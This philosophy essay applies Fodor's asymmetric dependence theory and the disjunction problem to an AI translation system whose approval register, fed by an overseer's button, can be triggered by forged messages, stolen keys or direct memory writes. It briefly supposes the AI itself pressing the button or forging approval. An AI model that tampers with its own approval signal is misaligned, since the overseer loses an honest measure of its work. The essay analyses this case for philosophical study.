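# What an AI's objective is about when its approval signal is tampered with: the disjunction problem and misrepresentation

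## The question, and Fodor's theory of what a state is about

In the philosophy of mind, mental content is what a thought, perception or desire is about. A belief's content determines what would make it true, and a desire's content determines what would satisfy it. Since the 1970s, some philosophers have tried to explain content in terms of causes. Roughly, a brain state is about dogs because dogs cause it. The problem with this explanation is that a fox in bad light, or a drug, can cause the same state.

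AI systems that seek human approval face a practical version of the same difficulty. Such a system needs an internal state that registers a person's approval of its work. The person's judgment reaches the system only through a signal, and anyone with access to the signal can produce it without the judgment. The internal state then occurs just as it would after honest approval. Whether the state is mistaken depends on what it is about. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor developed a theory of how a state comes to be about one of its causes and not the others. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight*, a paper that attacks the theory, calls it "probably the best known and most developed" causal theory.

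### Ruth's button

Ruth oversees an AI system that translates contracts. She reads each translation, and if she approves of it, she presses a button on her desk. The button sends a message over the network to a program on the AI's machine, which stores the number 1 in memory. When the AI reads that number, it goes into an internal state, S, called the trigger state, which is how it registers that Ruth has approved. The AI also has an objective, a goal-like state that steers its work towards whatever S stands for.

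From here on, "approval" means Ruth's favourable judgment of what the AI did. The approval signal is whatever carries that judgment to the AI, including the button press, the message and the stored number. Tampering means producing or changing the signal without the judgment.

Every link after Ruth's judgment can be tampered with. A colleague, or a robot arm under the AI's control, can press the button while she is at lunch. An intruder can forge the message without pressing the button. A program with access to the memory can write the 1 without sending a message, and an engineer who knew the AI's internals well enough could set S directly. None of this changes Ruth's judgment. If she likes a bad translation because it reads smoothly, she has still approved it, though for poor reasons, and nobody has tampered with the signal.

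Suppose the intruder forges the message and S occurs. There are three readings of what S is about. On the approval reading, it is about Ruth's approval. On the disjunctive reading, it is about approval or tampering, whichever has happened. On the signal reading, it is about the signal itself, such as the stored 1, wherever it came from.

| | Ruth approves and the signal arrives | Someone forges the message; Ruth has judged nothing | Ruth approves, but the network loses the message |
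|---|---|---|---|
| Approval reading | S true, objective met | S false, objective unmet | no S, but objective met |
| Disjunctive reading | S true, objective met | S true, objective met | no S, but objective met |
| Signal reading | S true, objective met | S true, objective met | no S, objective unmet |

The choice of reading matters because of the forgery case in the middle column. On the approval reading, the forgery makes S false and leaves the objective unmet, even if nothing inside the AI shows it. An AI that forged the message itself would still lack what it was after, like a man who wants to be loved and writes himself love letters. On the disjunctive reading, S is true, the forgery gives the AI what it was after, and there is nothing to correct. The forgery also makes S true on the signal reading, so those two readings are easy to confuse, and it takes a case like the lost message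 to distinguish them. The signal reading is also ambiguous, because S could be about the message or about the number. If some program writes a 1 straight into memory, S is false if it is about the message and true if it is about the number.

The content of S determines whether S is false when the message is forged, and so whether discovering the forgery would give the AI any reason, under its own objective, to act differently. Knowing that content is not enough to predict how the AI will behave, because a false S has the same effects inside the machine as a true one until something in the machine detects the difference.

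Philosophers built causal theories around detector-like states, such as those that register the presence of a dog. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the theories should cover desires and hopes as well as beliefs, but authors mostly leave the other attitudes aside to keep the exposition simple. S is detector-like, but the objective isn't, and it is harder to explain how a goal state gets its content. That problem becomes pressing with agents that can feed themselves false inputs. Until we reach those agents, we will assume that the objective gets its content from S. Applying the theory to an AI's approval register instead of a brain is a further step. It relies on an analogy that a reader who thinks machines have no content of their own may reject.

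### Why a simple causal theory leaves no room for error

Dennis Stampe started the recent discussion of causal theories in 1977, in part with a puzzle about photographs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* retells. Judy and Trudy are identical twins, so a photograph of one resembles both equally. A photograph is of Judy, rather than Trudy, because she played the right part in producing it. Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) made the causal idea more precise by borrowing from the mathematical theory of information. As Robert Cummins summarizes Dretske's notion in *Covariance II* and the chapter that follows it, a state carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so, given the state, is 1. The simplest statement of the approach, which Boghossian calls the basic formula in *Naturalizing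 Content*, is that a symbol expresses a property if it is a law that things with that property cause the symbol.

The formula mentions only laws and causes because these philosophers wanted to explain how anything in a physical world comes to be about anything else. An explanation that relied on meanings or intentions would assume what it was supposed to explain. The sign "%" means percent because people have agreed to use it that way, but thoughts cannot all get their meaning from agreement, since people need thoughts to agree on anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that anyone who built a genuinely thinking robot would therefore have to give some of its internal parts content by purely physical means. A programmer may have named the memory slot "approval", but that does not settle what S is about, because the name gets its meaning from the programmer. The question is whether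 S has any meaning that does not come from people in this way.

Suppose dogs regularly cause a brain state D in a person. By the basic formula, D is about dogs. One foggy evening, a fox at the end of the lane causes D. We would normally say that the person has mistaken the fox for a dog, so D is false. But foxes in fog also reliably cause D, so by the formula D is about dogs or foxes in fog. It follows that D was true and the person made no mistake.

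Objecting that the fox was a freak occurrence doesn't help either. *Covariance II* points out that some description of the circumstances will always be detailed enough to make the link reliable, because the fox did cause the state in those circumstances. So for any case the theorist wants to call an error, there is another account of the state's content on which it was not an error.

Fodor (1984) gave this problem its classic statement in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*. (Stampe and Dretske both worked at the University of Wisconsin.) He called an occurrence of a symbol "wild" when something other than the symbol's supposed object causes it. If correlation is what makes a symbol represent, wild occurrences can't be counted as false. The symbol correlates better with "dog or fox" than with dogs alone or foxes alone, so it represents the disjunction, and the occurrences that seemed wild are not.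 Philosophers have since called the task of explaining why a state with several kinds of cause is about one of them, rather than about their disjunction, the disjunction problem.

Some invented figures show how the disjunction problem arises in Ruth's case. Say S has occurred 100 times, 97 times after Ruth approved and 3 times after someone forged the message. Given S, the probability that Ruth approved is 0.97, and the probability that Ruth approved or someone forged the message is 1. Dretske's standard requires a probability of 1, so S carries the information that one or the other happened, but not the information that Ruth approved. The probability that the number 1 was in memory is also 1, so the signal meets the standard too. On the simplest causal theory, the disjunction is therefore one of the two default answers, though it can look contrived.

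Engineers who look inside a trained network would face the same problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use Fodor's problem against the claim that large models converge on a shared picture of reality. The evidence for convergence is that the models' internal activations are similar. Landau and Keren argue that similarity or correlation cannot show what an activation represents or distinguish a correct representation from an error. They accept "representation" as an engineer's term for an internal encoding, but object to inferring content from it. A researcher who found an activation in Ruth's AI that lit up after every approval would have a similar problem, because the same activation would have lit up after every stored 1.

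One reply is that S is about whatever causes it under normal conditions, which makes it about approval, since tampering is an abnormal cause. Stampe made a proposal of this kind, and Fodor examined it at length in 1984. He worried that a claim about what a state represents in normal conditions doesn't settle what it represents in abnormal ones. A tree adds one ring in a normal year, so the number of rings represents its age. Suppose a wood-boring insect leaves an extra ring. The rings would have represented the age correctly had conditions been normal, but it doesn't follow that they now represent it incorrectly, because they might represent the insect's work instead. Similarly, even if S is about approval while the network is secure, we still have the original problem of explaining why S is about approval after an intruder has broken in.

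Fodor thought that the appeal to normality works best for devices with a purpose. We take a voltmeter to register voltage, and not voltage-or-corroded-terminals, because we know what a voltmeter is for. But an artefact's purpose depends on what somebody intended, and the theory cannot appeal to intentions. In 1984 he concluded that it would have to rely on natural purposes of some kind, and he accepted the odd result that nobody can misrepresent anything in normal circumstances. Other philosophers have developed the appeal to purposes into a family of theories called teleosemantics, which matter most where an AI has a history of training, but Fodor himself later took a different approach.

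### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor made the new proposal in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990). Its central observation is that some things cause a symbol only because other things do. Cummins explains it with mice and shrews. Mice cause a person's mouse-symbol because they look mousey to him. Shrews cause it as well, but only because they also look mousey. *Covariance II* describes the shrew as one that "poaches" on a route from mice to the symbol. If mice did not cause the symbol, shrews would not either. If the person learned to tell shrews apart, shrews would stop causing the symbol but mice would still cause it. So the shrew link depends on the mouse link, but not the reverse. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence and claimed that it makes the symbol mean mouse.

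With S in place of the symbol and approval in place of mice, the theory comes to this. S is about approval if:

1. It is a law that approval causes S.
2. Approval has actually caused some occurrences of S.
3. For anything else that causes S, its power to cause S depends on approval's power to cause S, and approval's power does not depend on it.
4. The dependence in condition 3 holds at a given time. It is not a matter of which link came first.

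The law that Condition 1 requires can have exceptions. Hilary Putnam, in the chapter *A Theory of Reference*, explains that Fodor had in mind the laws of sciences such as geology, which hold other things being equal. So the law can still hold even if Ruth approves and the message gets lost.

The third condition is the most important, and Boghossian makes it exact in terms of possible worlds, which are ways things might have been, some nearer to the actual world than others. (Fodor mistrusted such translations, though he used them.) The condition compares worlds where only approval causes S with worlds where something else causes S and approval does not. The dependence is asymmetric if some world of the first sort is nearer to ours than any world of the second sort. Requiring approval to cause S in every possible world where forged messages do would be too strong, because there are surely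 remote worlds where S means something else and responds only to forgeries. In Ruth's office, a world of the first sort might be one where her messages carry a digital signature, which would shut out forgeries and let approvals through. The nearest world of the second sort is much less obvious, and a good deal of the argument over forged messages depends on what it is like.

Stated this way, the theory turns a question about meaning into a question about which causal links would survive the loss of which others, and each reading of S corresponds to a pattern. If tampering causes S only because approval does, the approval reading is right. If either link could be lost without the other, the disjunctive reading is right; *Covariance II* describes this independence as the mark of a genuinely disjunctive concept. If approval causes S only because the stored number does, while the number would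 cause S even if approval could not, the signal reading is right. Fodor's theory does not favour approval in advance. Most objections to it claim, in effect, that the dependence runs the wrong way in some important class of cases, or that there is no dependence.

The theory's way of ruling out the disjunctive meaning, dog or fox, is somewhat untidy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two laws, one that dogs cause D and another that dogs or foxes cause D. If the first law were broken, the second would break too, since foxes cause D only because dogs do. If the second were broken, the first could still hold, since dogs alone might be enough to cause D. The disjunctive law therefore depends on the dog law, and D means dog. The claim that the dog law could survive without the disjunctive one is shaky, because if dogs still cause D, it is hard to see in what sense dogs or foxes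 have stopped causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes acknowledge that Fodor gave different versions in 1987 and 1990, neither of which matches this account.

Fodor needs condition 4 to handle cases like Pavlov's dogs. Food makes a dog salivate, and after training, a bell does too. The bell link depends asymmetrically on the food link, because the bell has this effect only because food had it first. The first three conditions therefore wrongly imply that salivation means food. Salivation is not a thought, and a dog that salivates at a bell has not misrepresented the bell as food. Fodor's answer is that this dependence is historical, since it concerns how the bell came to have its effect. Condition 4 requires instead that breaking the main link at a given moment would break the other links at that same moment. A dog that suddenly stopped salivating at food might well go on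 salivating at bells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of someone who learns to apply a symbol to dogs purely by watching foxes. The dog link then owes its existence to the fox link, but that is no reason to say the symbol means fox.

Cummins finds the requirement "rather ad hoc", but Ruth's AI shows why something like it is needed. The engineers who built the system will have tried it on test messages long before Ruth used it, and S responds to her approval today only because it once responded to those tests. If history counted, S might be about test messages. The requirement also means that, on Fodor's theory, a year of honest approval before any tampering would not help to show that S is about approval.

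Condition 2 was added in 1990, and the encyclopedia's three-part summary of the theory leaves it out. A law can hold even if nothing has ever fallen under it, so it may be true that Ruth's approval would cause S although she has never approved of anything. If every approval message an AI received, from the first day, came from a script that ran while Ruth was on leave, the first condition could still be satisfied, since the button works. The second would fail, and this version of the theory would give no reason to say that S is about approval. The condition has a drawback, because it rules out one explanation of how the word "unicorn" gets its meaning. Without it, a defender could say that the meaning comes from a law linking unicorns to the word, which holds even though no unicorn has ever caused anyone to use the word.

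Fodor could accept such gaps because he offered the theory as a set of sufficient conditions, not necessary ones. People think about numbers, which cause nothing, so some contents must have another source. The theory can therefore show that S is about approval, but it cannot show that S is not, because a state that fails the conditions may still be about approval for some reason the theory does not cover. This limit protects the theory from many counterexamples, but if hardly any real state met the conditions, the theory would be true and useless. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* presses this point, arguing that one has to check whether the laws in actual cases stand in the required order, and that they do not.

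### Four kinds of troublesome cause

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four kinds of causes that a theory of content must exclude from what a state is about, and tests each theory against them. Three of these kinds have counterparts on Ruth's chain.

The question differs from the other cases. If you ask someone "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", the dog-symbol occurs in his mind even though no dog is present. He has made no mistake, and nobody has deceived him. Fodor emphasized cases like this because they refute any theory on which only a symbol's own object can cause it when nothing has gone wrong. Similarly, a request to Ruth's AI to list last month's approved translations might cause S, even though the request is not an approval and nobody has tampered with anything.

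Look-alikes, such as foxes in fog, wolves, stuffed dogs and papier-mâché dogs, cause the dog-symbol because they resemble dogs at some stage on the route to the symbol. A forged message of approval is also a look-alike. It reaches the AI by the same route as a real one, and it causes S because the two are alike at some point on that route.

Direct interference covers LSD, microelectrodes, brain tumours and random quantum events in the nervous system. An electrode in the right place causes the dog-symbol without resembling a dog in any way, and apparently would do so even if dogs had never caused the symbol. The electrode's counterpart is the program that writes the 1 into memory without any message, so it neither deceives a receiver nor imitates anything Ruth does.

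The last kind of competing cause is an intermediary. When someone sees a dog, light from the dog forms a pattern on the retina, which leads to the symbol. The dog is a distal cause, out in the world, and the retinal pattern is a proximal cause, close to the system's input. Both are present whenever the person sees a dog, so something has to explain why the symbol means dog and not retinal pattern. Ruth's message and the stored number are related to her judgment as the retinal pattern is to the dog. An AI that learned its reward by pointing a camera at a number on a screen would add further intermediaries, the displayed digits and the camera's image of them.

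## A forged message of approval

A forged message is a look-alike, the kind of cause that asymmetric dependence ought to handle best. Suppose the intruder has watched the traffic on Ruth's network and knows that each press of her button sends a message in a fixed format, with a header, the number of the translation and a code for "approved". He sends a message in that format. The program on the AI's machine compares every incoming message with a stored template and does not check who sent it. The forgery fits the template, so the program stores the number 1 and S occurs, although Ruth has not read the translation.

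### Breaking the links one at a time

Ruth's approvals cause S (the approval link), forged messages cause S (the forgery link), and anything that is either an approval or a forgery causes S (the disjunctive link). To apply Fodor's theory, we ask of each link whether the others would survive if it broke.

Suppose someone breaks the approval link by deleting the template. Ruth presses her button and the message arrives, but the program has nothing to compare it with, so S does not occur. Forged messages fail too, because they worked only by matching the template.

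With the template back in place, an engineer breaks the forgery link by giving Ruth's button a secret key, which is a long number. For each message, the button uses the key to compute a second number, called a signature, that nobody could produce without the key. The AI's program now stores a 1 only if the signature is right. The intruder has no key, so his messages fail, but Ruth's still get through. As the approval reading requires, the approval link survives the loss of the forgery link, even though the forgery link did not survive the loss of the approval link.

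The disjunctive link is harder to assess, because it isn't obvious when a disjunctive law has stopped holding. On a strict reading, the law holds only if each sort of message is enough to cause S. Signatures then break the disjunctive link but not the approval link, while deleting the template breaks both, so the disjunctive link depends on the approval link and not the other way round. On a looser reading, the law holds as long as either sort of message is enough. Signatures then don't break the disjunctive link, and nothing could break it without also breaking the approval link, so approval is no more basic than the disjunction. Fodor needs the strict reading. If we grant it to him, S is about approval, so the forged message made S false and the AI's objective is still unmet.

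Boghossian argues that the theory needs a possible world where S has only one kind of cause. A world with signatures would be one if approvals caused S there and forgeries didn't. But there might be two sorts of forgery, replays of Ruth's old messages and newly written ones, and every defence against one might let in the other. There would then be worlds where approvals and replays cause S, and worlds where approvals and new forgeries do, but there would be no world where approvals alone do. It would not follow that the links from forgeries to S depend on the link from approvals to S.

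Boghossian also doubts that anyone could describe a one-cause world for a human thinker without mentioning what the thinker believes. Someone who sees a currawong, but believes that there are no currawongs in Australia, may think he is looking at a magpie. Almost any belief could similarly lead from the wrong bird to the magpie-thought, so a description of a world where only magpies cause that thought would have to rule out an endless list of beliefs. A one-cause world is easier to describe for Ruth's AI, because its program has one input and one template, and an engineer could state exactly which messages get through. But Boghossian's problem would apply to an AI that read Ruth's email and worked out from her tone whether she was pleased, because almost any text could lead it to S given the right background beliefs.

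### Which break counts

The approval link can also break without the template being deleted. Suppose the maker of Ruth's button updates it to send messages in a new format, but nobody updates the AI's template. Ruth's approvals no longer cause S, but the intruder's messages still do because they use the old format. The forgery link has survived the loss of the approval link, whereas Fodor needs it to break too.

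| Change | Do Ruth's approvals still cause S? | Do forgeries still cause S? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes the AI's template | No | No |
| The AI requires a signature and the intruder has no key | Yes | No |
| Ruth's button changes its format and the template stays the same | No | Yes |
| The switch under Ruth's button wears out | No | Yes |

In *Covariance II*, Cummins finds the same difficulty in his example of mice and shrews, which both cause the mouse-symbol by looking mousey. If the look stopped causing the symbol, neither animal would cause it. But if mice caught a disfiguring disease and stopped looking mousey, shrews would still cause it. To get the asymmetry, we have to break the mouse link at the stage both animals share and the shrew link at the stage specific to shrews. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against using a different rule for each link, but he objects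 that a definition that needs this much adjustment no longer explains why the symbol means mouse.

In Ruth's office, the reading depends on which rule we use to break the links. If we always break the template, which both links share, they fail together. If we always break the stage before a message reaches the program, either link can fail without the other, which is the pattern of a disjunctive content. We get the approval reading only if we break the approval link at the template and the forgery link before it.

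*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* turns this into a general criticism. It argues that the link that supposedly fixes a symbol's content runs partly through a mechanism that the symbol's other causes do not use. Removing that mechanism breaks the link, but the other causes can still produce the symbol, so they do not depend on the link. In Ruth's case, the mechanism includes her reading of the translation, her judgment and her press of the button. The intruder uses none of these, so a worn switch stops her approvals but not his forgeries.

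Fodor might reply that a worn switch doesn't break the law that approval causes S, because the law holds only when other things are equal, and they aren't when the switch is worn or the network loses a message. This is a fair point, but it applies equally to signatures, which we could describe as interfering with forgeries that would otherwise cause S. If neither the worn switch nor the signatures break a law, we no longer have an example of the forgery link failing alone.

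In a 1988 reply that Boghossian quotes, Fodor also remarks that all the worlds in the comparison are impossible by the laws of our world, since each breaks a lawlike connection. That doesn't distinguish the two changes either, because a new message format and a signature are both compatible with the laws of nature.

Boghossian's version of the theory at least gives a rule, which is to compare how near the worlds are. Changing the format of Ruth's messages takes one setting on her button, while adding signatures takes a secret key and new software at both ends. If we count changes, the world where only forgeries cause S is nearer than the signature world, so S fails the condition for being about approval. Perhaps there is a simpler defence, such as a setting that makes the AI accept messages only from the network address of Ruth's desk, and then the two worlds would be about equally near.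 But it would be very odd if what S is about depended on how many settings an administrator had to change.

A more promising rule is to hold the office fixed and change only the AI, on the grounds that what a state is about should depend on the system that has the state. New formats and worn switches then don't count. Deleting the template does count, and it stops both sorts of message. If the intruder's messages come from a different address, adding an address check to the AI also counts, and it stops only the forgeries. This single rule gives the asymmetry. But it also lets us change the AI so that it accepts messages from every address except Ruth's, which stops the approvals and admits the forgeries. This change to the software is no bigger than the address check. It seems perverse, but Fodor would have to explain, without mentioning what S is about, why it takes us further from the actual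 world.

### A forgery signed with Ruth's key

Signatures distinguish Ruth's approvals from forgeries only while her key is secret. If the intruder copies the key, he can send messages that match hers bit for bit, and no test the AI could run on a message would show who sent it. If the AI stops responding to Ruth's messages, it also stops responding to forgeries, as before. But now it can't stop responding to forgeries without rejecting everything signed with that key, including Ruth's approvals. So even if we break each link in the way that best suits Fodor's theory, breaking either one also breaks the other.

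The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this problem with jade, and credits it to Adams and Aizawa (1994) and, implicitly, to McLaughlin (1991). Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once could not tell apart chemically. Anything that stopped jadeite from causing a person's jade-symbol would have stopped nephrite too, and vice versa, so by Fodor's conditions the symbol meant neither mineral. It did not mean jade either, because breaking the jade link would break the link to each mineral, and breaking the link to either mineral would break the jade link. Since every dependence is symmetric, the symbol has no content under the theory. The same reasoning, applied to the stolen key, rules out approval, forgery and the disjunction of the two.

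Boghossian's reconstruction gives a different result. On his reading, a symbol means whatever causes it in the nearest world where it has the fewest kinds of cause. If no world admits approvals without forgeries, the smallest set of causes contains both, and S is about approval or forgery. The difference matters to Ruth because, on Boghossian's reading, the forgery gives the AI what it was after. On the encyclopedia's reading, the theory doesn't determine what S is about. Fodor offered only sufficient conditions, so S might still be about approval for some reason the theory doesn't cover.

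Philosophers often discuss indistinguishable causes using Twin Earth. Putnam (1973) imagined a planet whose seas and lakes contain a liquid, XYZ, that nobody could tell from water at normal temperatures and pressures. On the widely accepted view, our word "water" does not refer to XYZ, although a visitor from Earth would at first call it water. This alone is no problem for Fodor, because we could tell the two apart in some circumstances, so there are worlds where H2O causes us to say "water" and XYZ doesn't. Boghossian therefore invents a substance, ABC, that behaves differently from water only in gravity too strong for any human to survive long enough to take a measurement, so we could never be in circumstances that let us tell the two apart.

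Whether the stolen-key forgery is more like XYZ or ABC depends on what else the AI can do. If messages are its only source of information, it is in the same position with forgeries as we are with ABC. If it can telephone Ruth and ask whether she approved, the forgery is like XYZ, and the call would expose it.

Fodor's answer to ABC was the actual-history condition, which requires a symbol's object to have caused some of its occurrences. ABC on Pluto has never caused anyone to say "water", so it drops out. In Ruth's office, the condition seems to protect the approval reading for as long as the intruder leaves the stolen key unused. (Even this is less clear than it looks, because every approval is also an instance of "approval or forgery", and so the disjunction has caused S at least as often as approval has.)

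Boghossian accepts that the condition seems to exclude ABC on Pluto, but then supposes that our own lakes and rivers contain traces of ABC. ABC would then sometimes cause people to say "water", so the condition would no longer exclude it. Yet "water" would still mean H2O, and the ABC would be an impurity, like iron pyrites in a sample of gold. Similarly, the intruder's first message with the stolen key makes forgery an actual cause of S. The actual-history condition can exclude only tampering that hasn't happened yet. S would be about approval until the first undetectable forgery, and would lose that content just when it first had something to misrepresent.

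Fodor partly conceded this. He described his revised theory as slightly "verificationist", meaning that it still ties what a symbol means to what somebody could check. On this version, a symbol can mean X only if someone could distinguish X from whatever else has actually caused the symbol. Fodor thought this demand was tolerable, but Boghossian doesn't see why it is any more tolerable than the original one, since the difference between water and ABC is just as real when the ABC is nearby.

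Boghossian's argument is more convincing for "water" than for S. He chose words like "water" and "gold" because it is widely accepted that they refer to the kind to which most local samples belong. He can use that account as independent evidence against the theory, but there is no agreed account of what S is about. We could borrow the majority rule, so that S is about approval as long as most of the messages are honest, but an intruder who sent more messages than Ruth could then change what S was about. Without such a rule, a defender of Fodor may accept that a device with one input, which could never tell approvals from forgeries, has a state that is about either.

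In his reply to Boghossian about XYZ, Fodor also appealed to what people would do if they could tell it from H2O. He pointed out that we are disposed to use "water" only for things of the same kind as our local samples. We could reach a world where "water" tracks H2O alone just by making the two liquids distinguishable. To reach a world where it tracks XYZ alone, we would also have to change that disposition, so that world is further away.

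Suppose someone gives Ruth's AI a list of the intruder's forged messages. If the AI has no way to use the list, Fodor has no disposition to appeal to. A more capable AI might remove the forged approvals from its records and ask Ruth to look at those translations. If it is already disposed to do this, that supports the approval reading even before anyone discovers the theft. Another AI might leave its records unchanged, which would favour the disjunctive reading or the signal reading. The reply can therefore give a definite answer, but the answer may differ between two AIs that receive messages in exactly the same way.

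The AI might also learn of the theft without learning which messages the intruder sent. *Covariance II* points out that learning about shrews may only leave people unsure which of the two animals they are seeing, and that doctors can understand how two diseases differ and still fail to tell them apart. An AI that knew only that somebody had stolen the key would do best to reject every message signed with it, including Ruth's, and both links would break again. The approval link would not survive alone until Ruth had a new key.

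Fodor took a different approach in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). He claimed that Twin Earth cases do not occur in our world or in worlds with similar laws. He also compared the match between what a state is about and how the mind processes it to the match between looking like a dollar bill and being one. The police suppress counterfeiting, so that match is reliable, though not perfect. In *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (1997), Brook and Stainton object that Fodor never identifies anything that plays the role of the police in Twin Earth cases, and instead explains why he doesn't need it.

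Stolen keys do occur, so Fodor could not dismiss them in this way. Staff in Ruth's office could act as its police by cancelling stolen keys and issuing new ones, but even if they kept forgeries rare, that would not make S about approval. We count forgeries as the exceptions and approvals as the rule only if we have already settled what S is about.

### The charge of circularity

A more basic objection is that if forgeries depend on approvals, they do so only because S already has its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes objections of this kind to Seager (1993), Adams and Aizawa (1994), Wallis (1995) and Gibson (1996). The dog-symbol in a brain is a neurochemical event, and we would expect all sorts of things to be able to cause it, so it is unclear why foxes would cause it only because dogs do. If the reason is that the symbol means dog and people associate foxes with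 dogs, the explanation assumes the meaning that Fodor wanted the dependence to explain.

In Ruth's office, forgeries depend on approvals in the sense that the intruder copied her format because he knew what it stood for, and he would not have bothered if her messages had no effect. This dependence explains why he sent the message but not why the message caused S. It also relies on the intruder's understanding of the message, which Fodor could not use.

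Cummins gives an example in which a symbol's meaning isn't settled by which of its causal links depends on the other. A tribe needs mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise catching shrews. One of them, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and wouldn't recognize one. Shrews cause her symbol only because the tribe wants mice, and mice would cause it only because she has practised on shrews, so neither link is more basic. Cummins thinks her symbol still means mouse, which is why she is wrong when a shrew causes it. An AI whose engineers trained it entirely on scripted approvals, before it had a real overseer, would be in a similar position. In both cases, though, the intuition seems to come from what the training was for, and a theory of meaning that doesn't appeal to purposes need not accommodate it.

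In *A Theory of Reference*, Hilary Putnam starts his version of the objection from how strange Fodor's questions are. If someone asked Putnam what would happen if cats didn't cause people to say "cat", he would ask what situation they had in mind. They might tell him to imagine that the word referred to something else. He could then answer, but Fodor's theory is supposed to define reference, so it cannot rely on worlds that we pick out by a change of reference.

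Putnam adds that such worlds would not help Fodor anyway. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to use the word "soldier", and we would expect this to continue as long as the word means soldier. The nearest worlds where pretenders don't have this effect are therefore worlds where the word has changed its meaning, and in those worlds real soldiers don't cause its use either. Fodor could appeal instead to worlds where people spot every pretender, but Putnam thinks that these are extremely remote, and that the knowledge they involve already presupposes a language. This objection is weaker for an ordinary forged message, because signatures are routine engineering and don't require superhuman detection. It is stronger when the key has been stolen, because nothing about the message then reveals the intruder.

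Fodor thought he could measure distance without relying on meaning. He claimed that reaching an XYZ-only world takes more changes than reaching an H2O-only world. He admitted that the extra change is to an intention, but said we can count it without describing it as one. Boghossian replies that the count works only if the two liquids are equally easy to detect. If a slight alteration to our noses would let us smell XYZ anywhere, while H2O stayed odourless and easy to confuse with other substances, then reaching the XYZ-only world would take a small physical change and a small change of intention, and reaching the H2O-only world would take a large physical change. Fodor can still make the H2O-only world nearer by giving extra weight to changes of intention, but that makes the theory circular. If he counts only physical changes, the theory may give the wrong meaning.

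We can construct the same case for Ruth. Suppose the intruder's clock is wrong, so that all his messages carry an impossible date. One line of code would make the AI respond only to his forgeries. Making it respond only to Ruth's approvals would require signatures, because other intruders may date their messages correctly. In physical terms, the world where the AI responds only to forgeries is therefore nearer than the world where it responds only to approvals. We can't dismiss the nearer world on the grounds that an AI with that line of code would have a quite different objective, because the theory was supposed to settle what the AI's objective is.

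Putnam also doubts that the notion of a cause is as independent of meaning as Fodor needs. If a pressure cooker with a stuck valve explodes, we say that the valve caused the explosion, not the absence of holes elsewhere in the vessel, though that contributed too. If every contributing factor counted as a cause, the program that reads Ruth's messages would be a cause of S. Her approvals would have no effect without the program, but the program would go on contributing to S if her approvals stopped, so by Fodor's conditions S might be about the program. To avoid this, Fodor needs the ordinary notion of a cause, which depends on our interests. Putnam argues that being interested in something already involves being able to think about it.

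The best reply to the charge of circularity is that we can describe how the program that reads Ruth's messages works without mentioning what anything means. The program compares one string of bits with another and stores a 1 if they match, and a forgery works because it matches the same template as a real message. Fodor made a similar point in 1987, arguing that a theory of content needs a reliable correlation between mind and world, and that it doesn't matter how the correlation comes about, even if the mechanism involves inference. Cummins objects that this identifies the mechanism without explaining it, because inference from stored knowledge already involves representation. But comparing bits is not inference from stored knowledge, so his objection is weak here, and the reply works better for a simple machine than for a human mind.

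Still, the comparison shows only that approvals and forgeries both depend on the template, not that forgeries depend on approvals. We could tie the template more closely to Ruth by having the program query her button for its current format whenever a message arrives, and compare the message with the answer. If the button changes its format, her approvals still get through and forgeries in the old format fail. If the button loses power, all forgeries fail. This is much closer to what Fodor needs, and the mechanism involves no meanings. But if the switch wears out while the electronics still work, the button still reports its format, and an intruder who copies that format can cause S when Ruth can't.

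More engineering would not remove this problem. Tampering, by definition, bypasses Ruth's judgment, so the route from her judgment to S must have some part that the intruder's route lacks. If that part breaks, her approvals will no longer cause S, but his forgeries still will. To conclude that S is about Ruth's approval, a defender of Fodor needs a reason to ignore such breaks that doesn't depend on what S is about. One possible reason is that the engineers built the program to register Ruth's approvals, but a defender of Fodor's theory can't appeal to their intentions.

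## A reward value written directly into memory

A forged message has to match the template in the AI's program. Suppose instead that another program on the same machine has permission to write to the AI's memory and puts a 1 in the slot where the AI looks for the result. The AI reads the 1 and S occurs, even though Ruth hasn't judged anything and no message has crossed the network.

Deleting the template stopped approvals and forgeries together, which was the best evidence that forgeries depend on approvals. Deleting it does not stop the direct write, which would cause S even if the template had never existed and Ruth had never approved of anything. S therefore fails Fodor's dependence condition for being about approval when the write is among its causes.

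A defender could break the approval link later, at the point where the AI reads the slot. Approvals and writes would then both fail, while withdrawing the other program's permission would stop only the writes, which would restore the asymmetry. But moving the break for each new kind of tampering looks like a way of protecting the answer we wanted. This strategy also fails when an engineer sets S directly, bypassing the slot. Nothing lies between the engineer's action and S, so no break in the approval link would stop the engineer.

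### Electrodes and drugs

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised this difficulty for brains, and in *Fodorian Semantics, Pathologies, and "Block's Problem"* (1993) they call it the pathologies problem. Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, quotes their main example, in which a person's symbol for cows is a pattern of activity in a set of neurons. Microelectrodes fired in the right sequence could produce that pattern, and their ability to do so doesn't seem to depend on cows' ability to produce it. Adams and Aizawa say much the same about a blow to the head, hallucinatory drugs, some brain tumours and chemical imbalances.

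The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes more generally that if someone could induce almost any brain event artificially, then almost every symbol has a possible cause that doesn't depend on what the symbol is about. Real symbols would then rarely or never satisfy Fodor's dependence condition, and his theory would have little to do with actual cognitive science. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, considers Fodor's conditions too strong, because items in human brains don't get their meaning by satisfying them, and also too weak, because some meaningless objects do satisfy them.

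Fodor's conditions don't imply that S is about approvals or direct writes, although Cummins treats independent links as the mark of a disjunctive concept. On the strict reading of disjunctive laws, which Fodor needed for the forged message, withdrawing the write permission breaks the law that approvals or writes cause S, but Ruth's approvals still cause S. Since the link from approvals to S doesn't depend on the disjunctive law, the disjunction fails the dependence condition.

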